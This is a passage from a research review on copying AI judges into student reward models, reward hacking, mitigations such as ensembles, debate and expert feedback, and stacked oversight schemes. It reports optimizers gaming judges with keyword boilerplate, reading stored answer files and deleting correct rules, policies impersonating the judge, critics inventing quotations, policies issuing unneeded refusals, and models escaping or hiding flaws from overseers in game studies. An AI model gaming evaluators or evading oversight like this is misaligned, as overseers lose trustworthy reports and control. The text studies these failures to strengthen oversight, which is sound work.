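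After every fixed number of policy updates, the judge scored new videos and the researchers trained the student on those scores, so their method is a compromise between distillation and direct use of the judge. The judge gave the resulting videos an average score of 8.52, compared with 7.74 for the best competing model. This alone would be weak evidence that the videos were better, because the student had learned from the same judge. A separate AI evaluator and a small blinded human study also supported the main ranking.

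Speed also affects which scorers researchers try. In *RLBFF* (2025), reasoning reward models were roughly a hundred times slower than single-token ones, so the researchers tested mixes of training data on single-token models and trained a reasoning model only on the best mix.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites by having an AI system use them, describes the advantages of each approach. An off-the-shelf judge offers the abilities of the strongest models without any training, for which many developers lack the data or compute. A reward model trained on enough data from the task itself can be more accurate and cheaper to run. A reward model can also be trained on labels from people instead of a judge, in which case it can be better than the judge for reasons unrelated to how closely it copies one.

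Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, used a third approach. On tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic and grades outputs against written criteria. Moonshot combines this with rewards for tasks whose answers a program can check. Using the model as its own critic avoids distillation errors because there is no separate student, but the critic is likely to share the policy's misconceptions, much as Lee and colleagues' dialogue model would have shared its own.

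No fidelity figures seem to be public for the reward models behind Kimi, Qwen, Nemotron, OLMo or Skywork-Reward, five well-known families of openly released models. Developers publish accuracy on benchmarks instead. *RM-Distiller*, for example, compares two scores that don't measure fidelity: 81.3 percent for Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 40 million examples, and 75.9 percent for an earlier version, trained on 80,000.

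### Judges with the final say in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of optimizing prompts against an AI judge in commercial systems. One language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, a scorer rates the results, and the loop keeps the version that scores best. Nobody trains a student or changes a model's parameters. The tasks were reviewing contracts, checking compliance with legal policies and rating code quality.

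In one compliance task, a judge checked whether the system's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's reasons. The optimizer noticed that the judge favoured certain terms and had the system begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system became no more precise at finding faulty clauses. (None of the test sets in the paper has a size that yields both percentages, so the number of explanations scored probably changed between the two measurements.)

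The judges also had consistent biases that an optimizer could exploit. One judge scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program kept using up memory until it crashed. A human expert scored it 1. The same judge gave a 4 to another program that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive.

Other failures came from the machinery around the judge:

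- Systems found stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100 percent on a contract test. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1 percent.
- A data-processing fault labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from the instructions to match the wrong labels.
- An optimizer replaced a judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable to the scoring program, which gave everything a 3 by default. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop chose the broken version.

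A student would not have prevented these failures, and would have learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. Wahi's account does not show how common each failure is, because it covers one practitioner's systems, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run.

Improving the judge was difficult. Wahi rewrote the code-quality judge's instructions over four rounds to make it less lenient, but its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3 to 42.6 percent. Having the judge write its explanation before the score, instead of after, then raised agreement to 51.9 percent.

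That last version had matched the reference scores on 80 percent of the 15 code directories used for tuning, which implies about 41 percent on the other 39. Some of the drop is probably overfitting, but the source of the reference scores also changed. Engineers had scored the first 15 directories. Wahi scored the rest with a language model tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so most of the test measured one model's agreement with another.

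## Measures that reduce copying error and judge error

Copying error and judge error need different measures. Most published ones reduce copying error, which is easier to study.

### Retraining the student on the policy's current outputs

The most direct remedy for a stale student is to have the judge score the policy's current outputs and retrain the student on those labels. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their four-round experiment. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 70-million-parameter student learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the student for 6,000 PPO steps.

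In the first round, the average gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at large divergences, provided the policy restarted from the original model each round. Students trained on the pooled labels from every round did better than those trained on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Pooling requires training on more data each round, so over four rounds the students train on ten batches of labels in total instead of four.

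Restarting the policy mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Policies that started from a mixture of old and new parameters improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover. A newly trained student can stop a policy from getting worse, but it may not undo what the policy has already learned.

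A developer who cannot afford new labels can reweight the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to labelled outputs that have become more likely under the current policy, so an output that is now 50 times as likely counts 50 times as much. In their experiments, this led to a higher final reward than standard training, without additional data. But reweighting cannot help with kinds of output missing from the old data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another approach that makes small, repeated updates to the reward model using information from the policy.

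RM-OPD, which Su and colleagues published in October 2026, also trains a student "on-policy", but here the term refers to the student reward model's own written judgments of a fixed collection of 74,000 answer pairs. The policy that the student will later train writes none of them. The training signal for each token of a judgment is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the student's, with extreme values cut off.

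Maths judgments were long and supplied 63 percent of the tokens, so Su and colleagues reweighted the subjects to keep maths from dominating. Without this step, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety. They also showed the teachers written criteria that the student never saw. This raised the student's accuracy by 1.7 points, but it also lengthened the student's judgments from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens, so scoring takes more compute.

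RM-OPD does not update the student as the policy changes, but a developer could add such updates by applying the method to the current policy's outputs. Su and colleagues evaluated the student on reward-model benchmarks and did not train a policy against it.

### Training on rare high-scoring outputs

Retraining waits for the policy to produce unusual outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, instead look in advance for the kind of output that a well-trained policy would write. They begin with a calculation of which scoring mistakes matter most. Suppose that the true scores of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the student's scores have the same spread but may rank the outputs differently. Let g(u) be the true score of an output to which the student gives a score of u. The policy that exactly maximizes the student's score with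 a KL penalty of weight β then has an average true score of

∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to outputs that the student scores highly. At β = 0.1, a perfect student leads to an average true score of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half of the outputs lowers this average by only 0.002, while reversing the better half lowers it to 0.60. The first reversal does little harm because those outputs all stay in the bottom half of the student's ranking. A mistake that placed a bad output near the top would do more harm, because that output would receive a very large weight.

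A weak policy rarely produces good outputs, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They used these outputs to refine lists of grading criteria rather than to retrain a neural student. GPT-4.1 wrote a list for each prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria an answer met. To refine a list, the researchers scored a pool of strong answers with it, took the top two, and had GPT-4.1 add criteria that distinguished them. Repeating this made the list better at separating excellent answers from merely good ones.

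They then trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. On medical prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers over those of a stronger model 21.7 percent of the time when training used the initial criteria. This rose to 26.5 percent after one refinement with a pair of very good answers, and to 34.4 percent after four refinements with more varied ones. Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the criteria, these figures mostly measure how closely the policy matches GPT-4.1's preferences. But the policy's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, refinement delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

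The initial criteria agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40 percent of pairs of good answers and 66 percent of pairs of weaker ones, counting ties as wrong. Four refinements raised agreement on good answers, as intended, but only to between 48 and 49 percent. This low agreement partly explains why overoptimization returned.

Simply adding strong models' answers to an ordinary student's training data was less successful. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 5,000 such answers and 5,000 from the policy, the extra answers did not make it a better guide for training. They suggest the model may learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing, and note that other groups have succeeded with far more data.

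### Ensembles of students

Averaging several students cancels some of their individual mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of several finished answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in the random seed used for reward training. Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared flaws that policies still exploited.

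Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what averaging can and cannot remove. Averaging J students whose errors have equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ divides that variance by J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent votes described earlier. The average disagreement among the students is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five students, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the ensemble's error variance is 0.52 and the disagreement is 0.48. If ρ is 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. The students then seem more trustworthy because they agree more, even though averaging them removes very little error.

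Averaging the scores of students trained on one judge can reduce copying error, but not the systematic errors they all inherit from the judge. The failed majority votes on former capitals suggest that combining several judges may not reduce these errors either. The shared errors also cannot be detected from the students' scores alone. If every student overrates flattering summaries by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if those summaries were two points better.

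Later training experiments that combined several models have had mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated a policy's solutions to school maths problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but both kept rising late in training as the policy's accuracy fell. Wolf and colleagues averaged the students from successive rounds. They found no clear benefit over using the latest student when each had 70 million parameters, but with 160 million, averaging nearly matched the results from pooling all the labels.

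Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, whose members share most of their parameters and differ only in their final layers or in small add-on modules. The versions with add-on modules worked better against reward hacking.

### Discounting scores that could easily change sign

In GRPO and similar algorithms, an answer's advantage is how far it scores above or below its group's average. A student that gets the sign of the advantage wrong pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the influence of answers for which the sign looks unreliable.

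Their method uses the student's final layer, which turns a list of numbers describing an answer (its features) into a score. For an answer with advantage A, features h and group-average features h̄, the smallest change to the final layer's weights that would flip the sign has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious training is. Suppose two answers both score 0.6 above average, but the first answer's features are 3 units from the group's average and the second's are 12 units away. Dividing 0.6 by each distance gives Δ values of 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the first answer half as strongly as usual and makes the second, more unusual answer less likely despite its high score.

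Ono and colleagues used the gold-judge design and trained policies with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the finished policy's answers to human-written reference answers. The ensemble consisted of three smaller students, and training penalized answers on which they disagreed.

| Task and policy | Before training (%) | One student (%) | Ensemble (%) | Sign method (%) |
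|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The sign method helped most where ordinary training went badly and made little difference for the two Qwen summarizers. It also helped more when the student had learned from few labels. The ensemble did worse than a single student on every summarization task. This may be partly because its members were smaller, although larger members did not help the smallest policy.

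These results probably make every method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose each one's settings by the gold judge's win rate. The sign method still needs a KL penalty, because gold scores collapsed under a very weak penalty whether or not the method was used. It also catches only signs that a small change to the student would reverse. If the student is confidently wrong, giving a large advantage to a bad answer whose features look ordinary, Δ is large and the method has almost no effect on that answer.

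### Updating a reward model with expert feedback

Reducing judge error requires information that the judge doesn't already have. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a method for cases where experts can assess outputs well but can assess only a few thousand of them. The developer trains the policy with a proxy reward model until the experts' scores start to fall, then stops to collect new expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, updates the proxy and continues training.

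In one test, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. In both, the proxy started as a copy of the model that became the policy. The expert was a larger Claude Opus model, which wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training against the unmodified proxy achieved only 8 percent of that gain for stories and 39 percent for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

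Changing the proxy's instructions based on the feedback brought the figure to about 35 percent on both tasks, which was no improvement for the plans. Training the proxy on the expert's full critiques worked much better. These proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for them to fail. On stories, the method achieved about 80 percent of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training, and the full gain with three times fewer. On plans, it achieved the full gain with ten times fewer.

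Proxies trained only on the expert's scores began to fail within 200 steps of each update. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that copying a judge's reasoning makes a student harder to exploit. A proxy also learned as much from the critiques alone as from the critiques and scores together, which is useful if people find it easier to explain a judgment than to score it.

Ye and Benton then trained new story-writing policies from the beginning, using proxies saved after different rounds. Only the proxies from the second and third rounds led to the full gain. The first-round proxy had been trained on only the starting policy's stories. An agreement test on those stories would not have revealed the difference, because all the proxies matched the expert about equally well on them.

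Because Claude both gave the feedback and measured the result, the experiment shows only that the method reduces copying error. It would reduce judge error only if people, or some other source more reliable than the judge, took Claude's place. Even with the savings, if a researcher needed half an hour to review each plan, the first 3,000 reviews alone would take 1,500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

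People's written reasons can also improve the judge itself. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used annotators' one- or two-sentence explanations for their preferences to train judges. The same model served as teacher and student, but only the teacher saw the explanation. As the student wrote its own judgment, it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. On subjective categories of benchmark questions, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right.

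### Debate training

Another way to help a judge is to show it an argument against the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style maths problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both solver and critic, writing a solution and then a short argument that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The experiment used no student reward model, so any overrating was judge error.

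When the judge worked without a critic, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while its reward kept rising. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of solutions included text that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate with the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training on the judge's rewards alone and training on true answers, or about 45 percent.

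The higher peak is a modest gain. The stability after it may matter more, because on most tasks that need an AI judge, a developer has no answer key and cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, debate with one critique became less effective. Letting the solver reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the unweakened judge.

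The critic also exploited the judge, which favoured long critiques. Without a length limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting the critic's visible output to between 50 and 150 words, with no limit on its private reasoning, but the limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, critics used capital letters and insisted that flaws were "catastrophic", and against the weakened judge they invented quotations.

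Several simpler measures failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once sped up reward hacking, and asking for solutions in numbered steps lowered peak performance. A critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Debate might work less well outside maths, where persuasive but wrong arguments are harder to tell from good ones.

### Costs and tests

The papers rarely report costs in comparable units. The table lists what they do report, with the kind of test behind each measure.

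| Measure | Error it targets | Test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new outputs (Wolf and colleagues) | Copying error | Full policy training, 410M policy | New judge labels every round; student training grows if labels are pooled |
| RM-OPD (Su and colleagues) | Copying error | Reward-model benchmarks | Training on 16 GPUs, hours not given |
| Refined criteria (Zhang and colleagues) | Copying error | Full policy training, 8B policy | GPT-4.1 calls for each prompt, total not given |
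| Ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Copying error | Full policy training and best-of-n | Several students to train and run |
| Sign method (Ono and colleagues) | Copying error | Full policy training, up to 6.9B | 7.47 seconds per step, against 7.54 without it (Pythia 1B) |
| Expert feedback (Ye and Benton) | Judge error, if the expert is better than the judge | Full policy training, Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 | 3 to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training |
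| Annotators' reasons (Hong and colleagues) | Judge error | Judge benchmarks | Written explanations for the training pairs |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Judge error | Full policy training, model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | More training steps, total not given |

The sign method adds almost no time because the student already computes the features when it scores an answer. Debate is slower because only half of each batch trains the solver, and because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The effect on a policy is hard to predict for measures tested only on benchmarks, since students with similar agreement have led to opposite outcomes in training.

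### Auditing a student during training

Suppose a developer has the judge rescore 300 of the policy's current outputs, picked at random, and counts a gap of three or more points on a ten-point scale as a serious disagreement. If serious disagreements occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an audit finds no serious disagreements, the 95 percent upper bound on their rate is about 1 percent. A single serious disagreement would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. The threshold for counting a disagreement as serious has to be larger than the judge's own inconsistency. In Ye and Benton's experiment, for example, repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

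The audit bounds copying error only, so Liu and colleagues' Llama policy could have passed it late in training, when the student and the judge overrated the same refusals. To check for judge error, the developer needs people or another outside source. If people read 300 outputs and find no serious failures, the same arithmetic gives a bound of 1 percent, or about 1.4 percent if they would notice only 70 percent of serious failures. Using one stronger AI judge instead is less informative than it may seem, because Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a reference look exactly like an error shared by all the scorers under test. Two references with unrelated errors, such as an answer checker and a model from another family, can separate random reference errors from a shared scorer error.

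An audit's result also becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the developer has to repeat the audit. In a 1,200-step run like Liu and colleagues', auditing every 50 steps would take 24 audits and 7,200 judge scores, about 0.6 percent of the number needed to score everything directly. However, each audit's bound would have to rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent for the developer to have 95 percent confidence in all 24 at once.

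A single audit can easily miss rare failures. If the student badly overrates one output in 1,000, a random sample of 300 contains no such output 74 percent of the time. A training batch of 1,024 contains about one on average, so the policy can begin learning from the mistake before an audit finds it. The developer is more likely to find these outputs by also rescoring those with the highest student scores, where overrated outputs tend to be more common. The developer needs to count those results separately, because they are not a random sample and the 1 percent bound does not apply to them.

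## What the evidence means for oversight built on AI feedback

An audit only helps if the auditor can tell a good output from a bad one. People can do this for a summary of a Reddit post, but not for a million lines of code. Scalable oversight is the attempt to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Some proposals stack these helpers, so that each system helps train or check a more capable one. A judge and its student reward model form a short stack of this kind, so experiments on them give some evidence about whether taller stacks would work.

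### Proposals for stacking evaluators

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification, which alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of an AI model and combining their answers. In the distillation step, the developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions.

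In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version of this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the person. The researchers trained a "human predictor" to imitate how that program split questions and combined answers, and used the predictor to generate most of the training data. The main model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per problem, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

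The experiment also shows how errors carry over from one level to the next. The main model was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the main model was one level shallower, because each deeper problem needed several correct answers at once. Accuracy on the deeper problems still rose as the shallower answers improved.

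These problems were easier than training a policy against a reward model. The program always split questions correctly, and the main model learned by imitation, so no optimizer was searching for answers that a scorer would overrate. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many real applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximize it, which would introduce a search for such answers.

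Recursive reward modelling includes the search from the start. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe how a person first trains one agent through a reward model, as in RLHF, and then uses that agent to help evaluate the next. To train a novel-writing agent, for example, the person might rely on assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar. The person's share of the evaluation shrinks at each level. The evaluation has to cover everything that matters, because the next agent might arbitrarily change any aspect it neglects. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from level to level or training can dampen them.

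Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a stack would succeed. In their model of nested oversight, a trusted system (the Guard) oversees a stronger, untrusted one (the Houdini), which becomes the next Guard if the oversight succeeds. They give each system an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

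1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has to win at every step, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the steps. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Suppose ratings in both roles rise point for point with general capability, and a Guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, oversight succeeds 24 percent of the time with one step, 58 percent with two, 68 percent with four and 61 percent with ten. If the Guard has no such advantage, one step is best.

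Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games between language models, then estimated the success rate with the best number of steps. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5 |
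| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4 |

The Debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. All four figures are extrapolations, because the researchers played only single steps and multiplied the rates. They note that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or dampen errors. In the four-step example, each step succeeds 91 percent of the time, and multiplying the rates gives 68 percent overall. If one weakness caused every failure, all four steps would succeed or fail together, and the overall rate would be 91 percent. Shared errors can therefore do less harm in a chain, where one failed step makes the whole chain fail, than in a panel of judges who are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

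The estimates do not transfer directly to reward models. The Houdinis were prompted to defeat oversight, whereas a policy can exploit a student's errors without any such intention. The oversight model also assumes that any system that passes is fully trustworthy, so it cannot represent a small error that survives one step and causes problems later.

### What a stack needs from each copy

In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the human predictor had to respond to answers from a model that kept changing, so they updated the predictor throughout training. They also had to make sure the training questions covered every subquestion that might come up.

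In recursive reward modelling, the reward model has to be right about behaviour the agent has not yet tried. In an Atari example from Leike and colleagues, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score plummeted. In nested oversight, a new Guard has to assess a successor that may not have existed when the Guard was trained.

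All three proposals therefore need copies that remain reliable on the outputs the next system will learn to produce. Agreement on ordinary outputs does not establish this, since Liu and colleagues' students agreed with the judge to a similar degree but led to opposite results.

A stack also has to correct errors faster than they build up. In a simple model, each round passes on a share r of the existing error and adds a new amount a:

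error after round k + 1 = r × (error after round k) + a

If r is below 1, the error levels off at a / (1 − r). With a = 2 points, this limit is 4 points at r = 0.5 and 20 points at r = 0.9. If r is 1, the error grows by 2 points per round without limit. At r = 1.2, it reaches about 52 points after ten rounds.

No experiment seems to have measured r for a series of reward models, but two earlier results give a rough idea of its size. In Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage, the second generation of models kept 82 to 94 percent of the first generation's advantage with a related judge. Those models wrote answers instead of scoring them, and nobody tried to remove the advantage. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the Llama policy refused to name capitals of former states about 1.4 times as often as its Gemma judge rejected them, so r was about 1.4 for that category.

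### The case for stacking

People could not supply the labels themselves. If a person took one minute per output, scoring the 1.2 million outputs in one of Liu and colleagues' training runs would take about 20,000 hours. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. Without AI feedback, developers would often have to train on far less feedback or only on tasks that a program can check.

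Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed route is quick. Leike and colleagues concede that this advantage can disappear for yes-or-no questions. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. Later experiments weaken this suggestion, because a policy can also use its explanation to persuade, as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did when it justified its refusals. Debate training reduces this kind of problem.

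Amplification might repair a copy's mistakes. Suppose a final answer depends on ten subanswers, each wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one subanswer is wrong 9.6 percent of the time. Asking three copies each subquestion and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 0.3 percent. But voting does not remove shared errors, which are especially likely among copies of one model.

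A final argument is that a student can outperform its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap between the teacher and the same strong model trained on correct labels the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60 and the model trained on correct labels scores 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered 50 percent. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent.

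Results were much worse for reward models, which usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles but did not improve reward models in preliminary experiments. Students copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer. The researchers did not train policies against any of these reward models.

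*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proposes that weak labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. A student distilled from a large judge is smaller than its teacher and has less of this knowledge. Weak-to-strong results are therefore more relevant when a system supervises a stronger successor than when a small model copies a judge.

Newer results show these gains can be fragile. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion parameters on labels from models with one to two billion, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One student was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on familiar data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another dataset. Adding a penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those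 of the original pretrained model often helped, in one case raising the gain on a new dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But another student trained with the penalty beat its teacher by 0.33 points on familiar data and fell 2.61 points behind it on a different dataset. The test answers had not been optimized to score well with these students, so the tests were easier than use in training would be.

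### Objections and replies

Critics of stacking can point out that models share errors, that asking a judge again cannot reveal its own errors, and that a student may agree closely with its judge because both have the same weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents are used for safety research, undetected systematic errors could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

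Defenders can reply that simple outside checks exposed the failures described so far. Liu and colleagues found the useless refusals by reading 100 outputs, and Yue and Vance found the lost capitals by counting refusals in each category. A stack does not need a perfect judge if people find serious errors before training spreads them.

However, people could recognize those errors, whereas stacking is meant for tasks where they may not. Researchers can partly address this by testing a stack on tasks that experts can check, while limiting how much expert help the stack receives. Ye and Benton's experiment uses this design, with a strong model in place of the expert. Success in such a test may not carry over to harder tasks, since Le and colleagues' student models sometimes lost their advantage when only the dataset changed.

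Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. In every setup they tried, a policy trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge. If they are right, adding more levels of fixed judges would not solve the problem, and each level would need something that adapts, such as a critic trained alongside the policy. They warn that debate also depends on both sides trying to win, since two misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge.

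Training one student on one judge's feedback has succeeded in some cases. For example, people preferred Lee and colleagues' summaries to those of the starting policy. Evidence for longer chains comes mainly from toy problems and extrapolations from games. The objections are therefore a reason to add links slowly and check each one from outside the chain, but they do not show that longer chains must fail.

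### Where people's time is most useful

People are most needed to measure judge error on the outputs of trained policies, because nothing inside the chain can measure it. Collecting more human labels on ordinary outputs is less useful if the judge already agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. This priority follows from the definitions of the two errors, and experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Yue and Vance support it.

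These checks need to happen during training. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse overoptimization once it had occurred, as did Wolf and colleagues when they continued training a damaged policy. In their experiments with prompted reward models, Ye and Benton used about 100 expert assessments at each check to see whether average quality had fallen. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall of 5 points would usually be clear. Developers should also save earlier versions of the policy so they can return to them.

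Measuring how well a student tracks an expert takes many more assessments. Ye and Benton give a simple argument for what to measure. Suppose each training step changes an output's probability in proportion to its advantage, A, under the student's scores. If R is the expert's score for the output and η is the step size, the expert's average score changes by about

η × E[R × A]

The useful quantity is therefore the correlation between the student's and the expert's scores for different answers to the same prompt, measured on the current policy's outputs. Ye and Benton needed roughly 1,000 assessments to measure it well. Collecting that many is practical when an AI judge takes the expert's role, so developers can save people's time for assessing quality.

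Ye and Benton's results with Claude's critiques suggest that when people assess outputs, written reasons may be more useful than scores. Ye and Benton also tried choosing which stories to send for feedback, picking those on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most or those on which proxy and expert disagreed most. Neither method worked better than picking at random, but they tested this only for feedback added to the proxy's prompt, which had room for no more than ten examples. The earlier advice to rescore the highest-scoring outputs is meant instead to find failures, and it rests on argument rather than experiment.

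Kenton and colleagues expect people's role to shift towards designing the rules of training, auditing the results and revising the rules. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

### What to report about a student reward model

The table lists what would be more informative than benchmark accuracy and how well the evidence supports each item.

| What to report | Why it matters | Support |
|---|---|---|
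| The judge's version and instructions, the student's base model, and how both are related to the policy and the evaluator | Related models can share weaknesses or favour one another | Experiments |
| Whether the student learned from scores, comparisons or written reasoning | Students with similar agreement can lead to opposite outcomes | Experiments, with few judges |
| Agreement with the judge on ordinary outputs, alongside the judge's agreement with itself | Some disagreement may come from the judge's inconsistency | Argument |
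| Correlation with the judge on the policy's outputs at several points in training | It falls during training, and faster for students that are easier to exploit | Experiments |
| Agreement with the judge on the highest-scoring outputs, reported separately | Overrated outputs tend to be more common there | Argument from the mathematics of selection |
| The student's and the judge's accuracy on the final policy's outputs, by category, against people or an answer key | An average can hide the loss of a whole category | Experiments |
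| The number of samples in best-of-n, or the training steps and KL divergence reached | A student that works under light optimization may fail under more | Experiments and mathematics |

A positive correlation with the judge's scores is not enough to call a student safe. In some of Ye and Benton's later training rounds, the proxy's scores were positively correlated with the expert's, yet training against the proxy still lowered the scores the expert gave. Correlation was more useful for choosing between proxies made by the same procedure.

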